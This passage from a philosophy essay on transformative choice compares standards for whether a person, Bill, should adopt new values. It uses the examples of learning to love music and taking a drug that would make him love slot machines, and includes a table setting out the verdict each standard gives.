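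The scores rest on two questionable assumptions. The first is that a point means the same to both selves. If the music lover's feelings were twice as strong, so that his scores were 8 and 12, Bill would choose football only if *w* were more than 4/9. The second is that the music lover's score for football counts. But if Bill keeps coaching, the music lover will never exist, and Bill's later self will presumably still give football 8. If we judge each option only by the selves who would exist if Bill chose it, football scores 8 and music at most 6, so he would choose football whatever the value of *w*.

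Wallace and Kiesewetter mention a more general worry about counting future desires. If reason requires Bill to consider what he will want later but doesn't want now, we may wonder why it doesn't also require him to consider what other people want. The children on his team already exist, whereas he may never become the music lover.

### Music and slot machines

To compare these standards, suppose someone also offers Bill a drug that would make him love slot machines. He currently values slot machines at 0. After taking the drug, he would value them at 10 and football at only 1.

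| Standard | Learning to love music | Taking the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one's present goals (Bostrom) | Only if it serves something Bill already wants | No, unless it serves something he already wants |
| Make a vague end specific (Richardson) | Yes, if music fits his idea of a well-spent evening | No, unless slot machines fit it too |
| Find something to live for (Schmidtz) | Yes, if music would absorb him | Probably not, if he would care about little else |
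| Learn a value one can't yet fully see (Callard) | Yes | No, because the drug would do the work and he would learn nothing |
| Weigh present and later values (Pettigrew) | Yes, if *w* is below 2/7 | Yes, if *w* is below 9/17 |

Surprisingly, the last row implies that, with equal weights, Bill should refuse to learn about music but take the drug, because the drug would leave him with such strong preferences. Someone who finds this absurd could give less weight to values that come from a drug. But then we would be judging the later self partly by how he came to exist, rather than by the scores alone.

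Slot machines are harder to rule out if Bill comes to love them without a drug. He could read about their history, make friends at the casino and learn to notice differences between machines that other people miss. Callard's description of the music student would fit him quite well. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* discusses someone whose most urgent desire is to spend his evenings howling at the moon, and argues that any standard for what he should want would have to be independent of the desires he happens to have. Music lovers who look down on the casino rely on a standard of that kind.

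A Humean can do without one if Bill cares about enough other things. He probably wants to stay solvent, sleep at night and see his family, and these wants give him good reasons to avoid the casino, but no reason to avoid a lawn.
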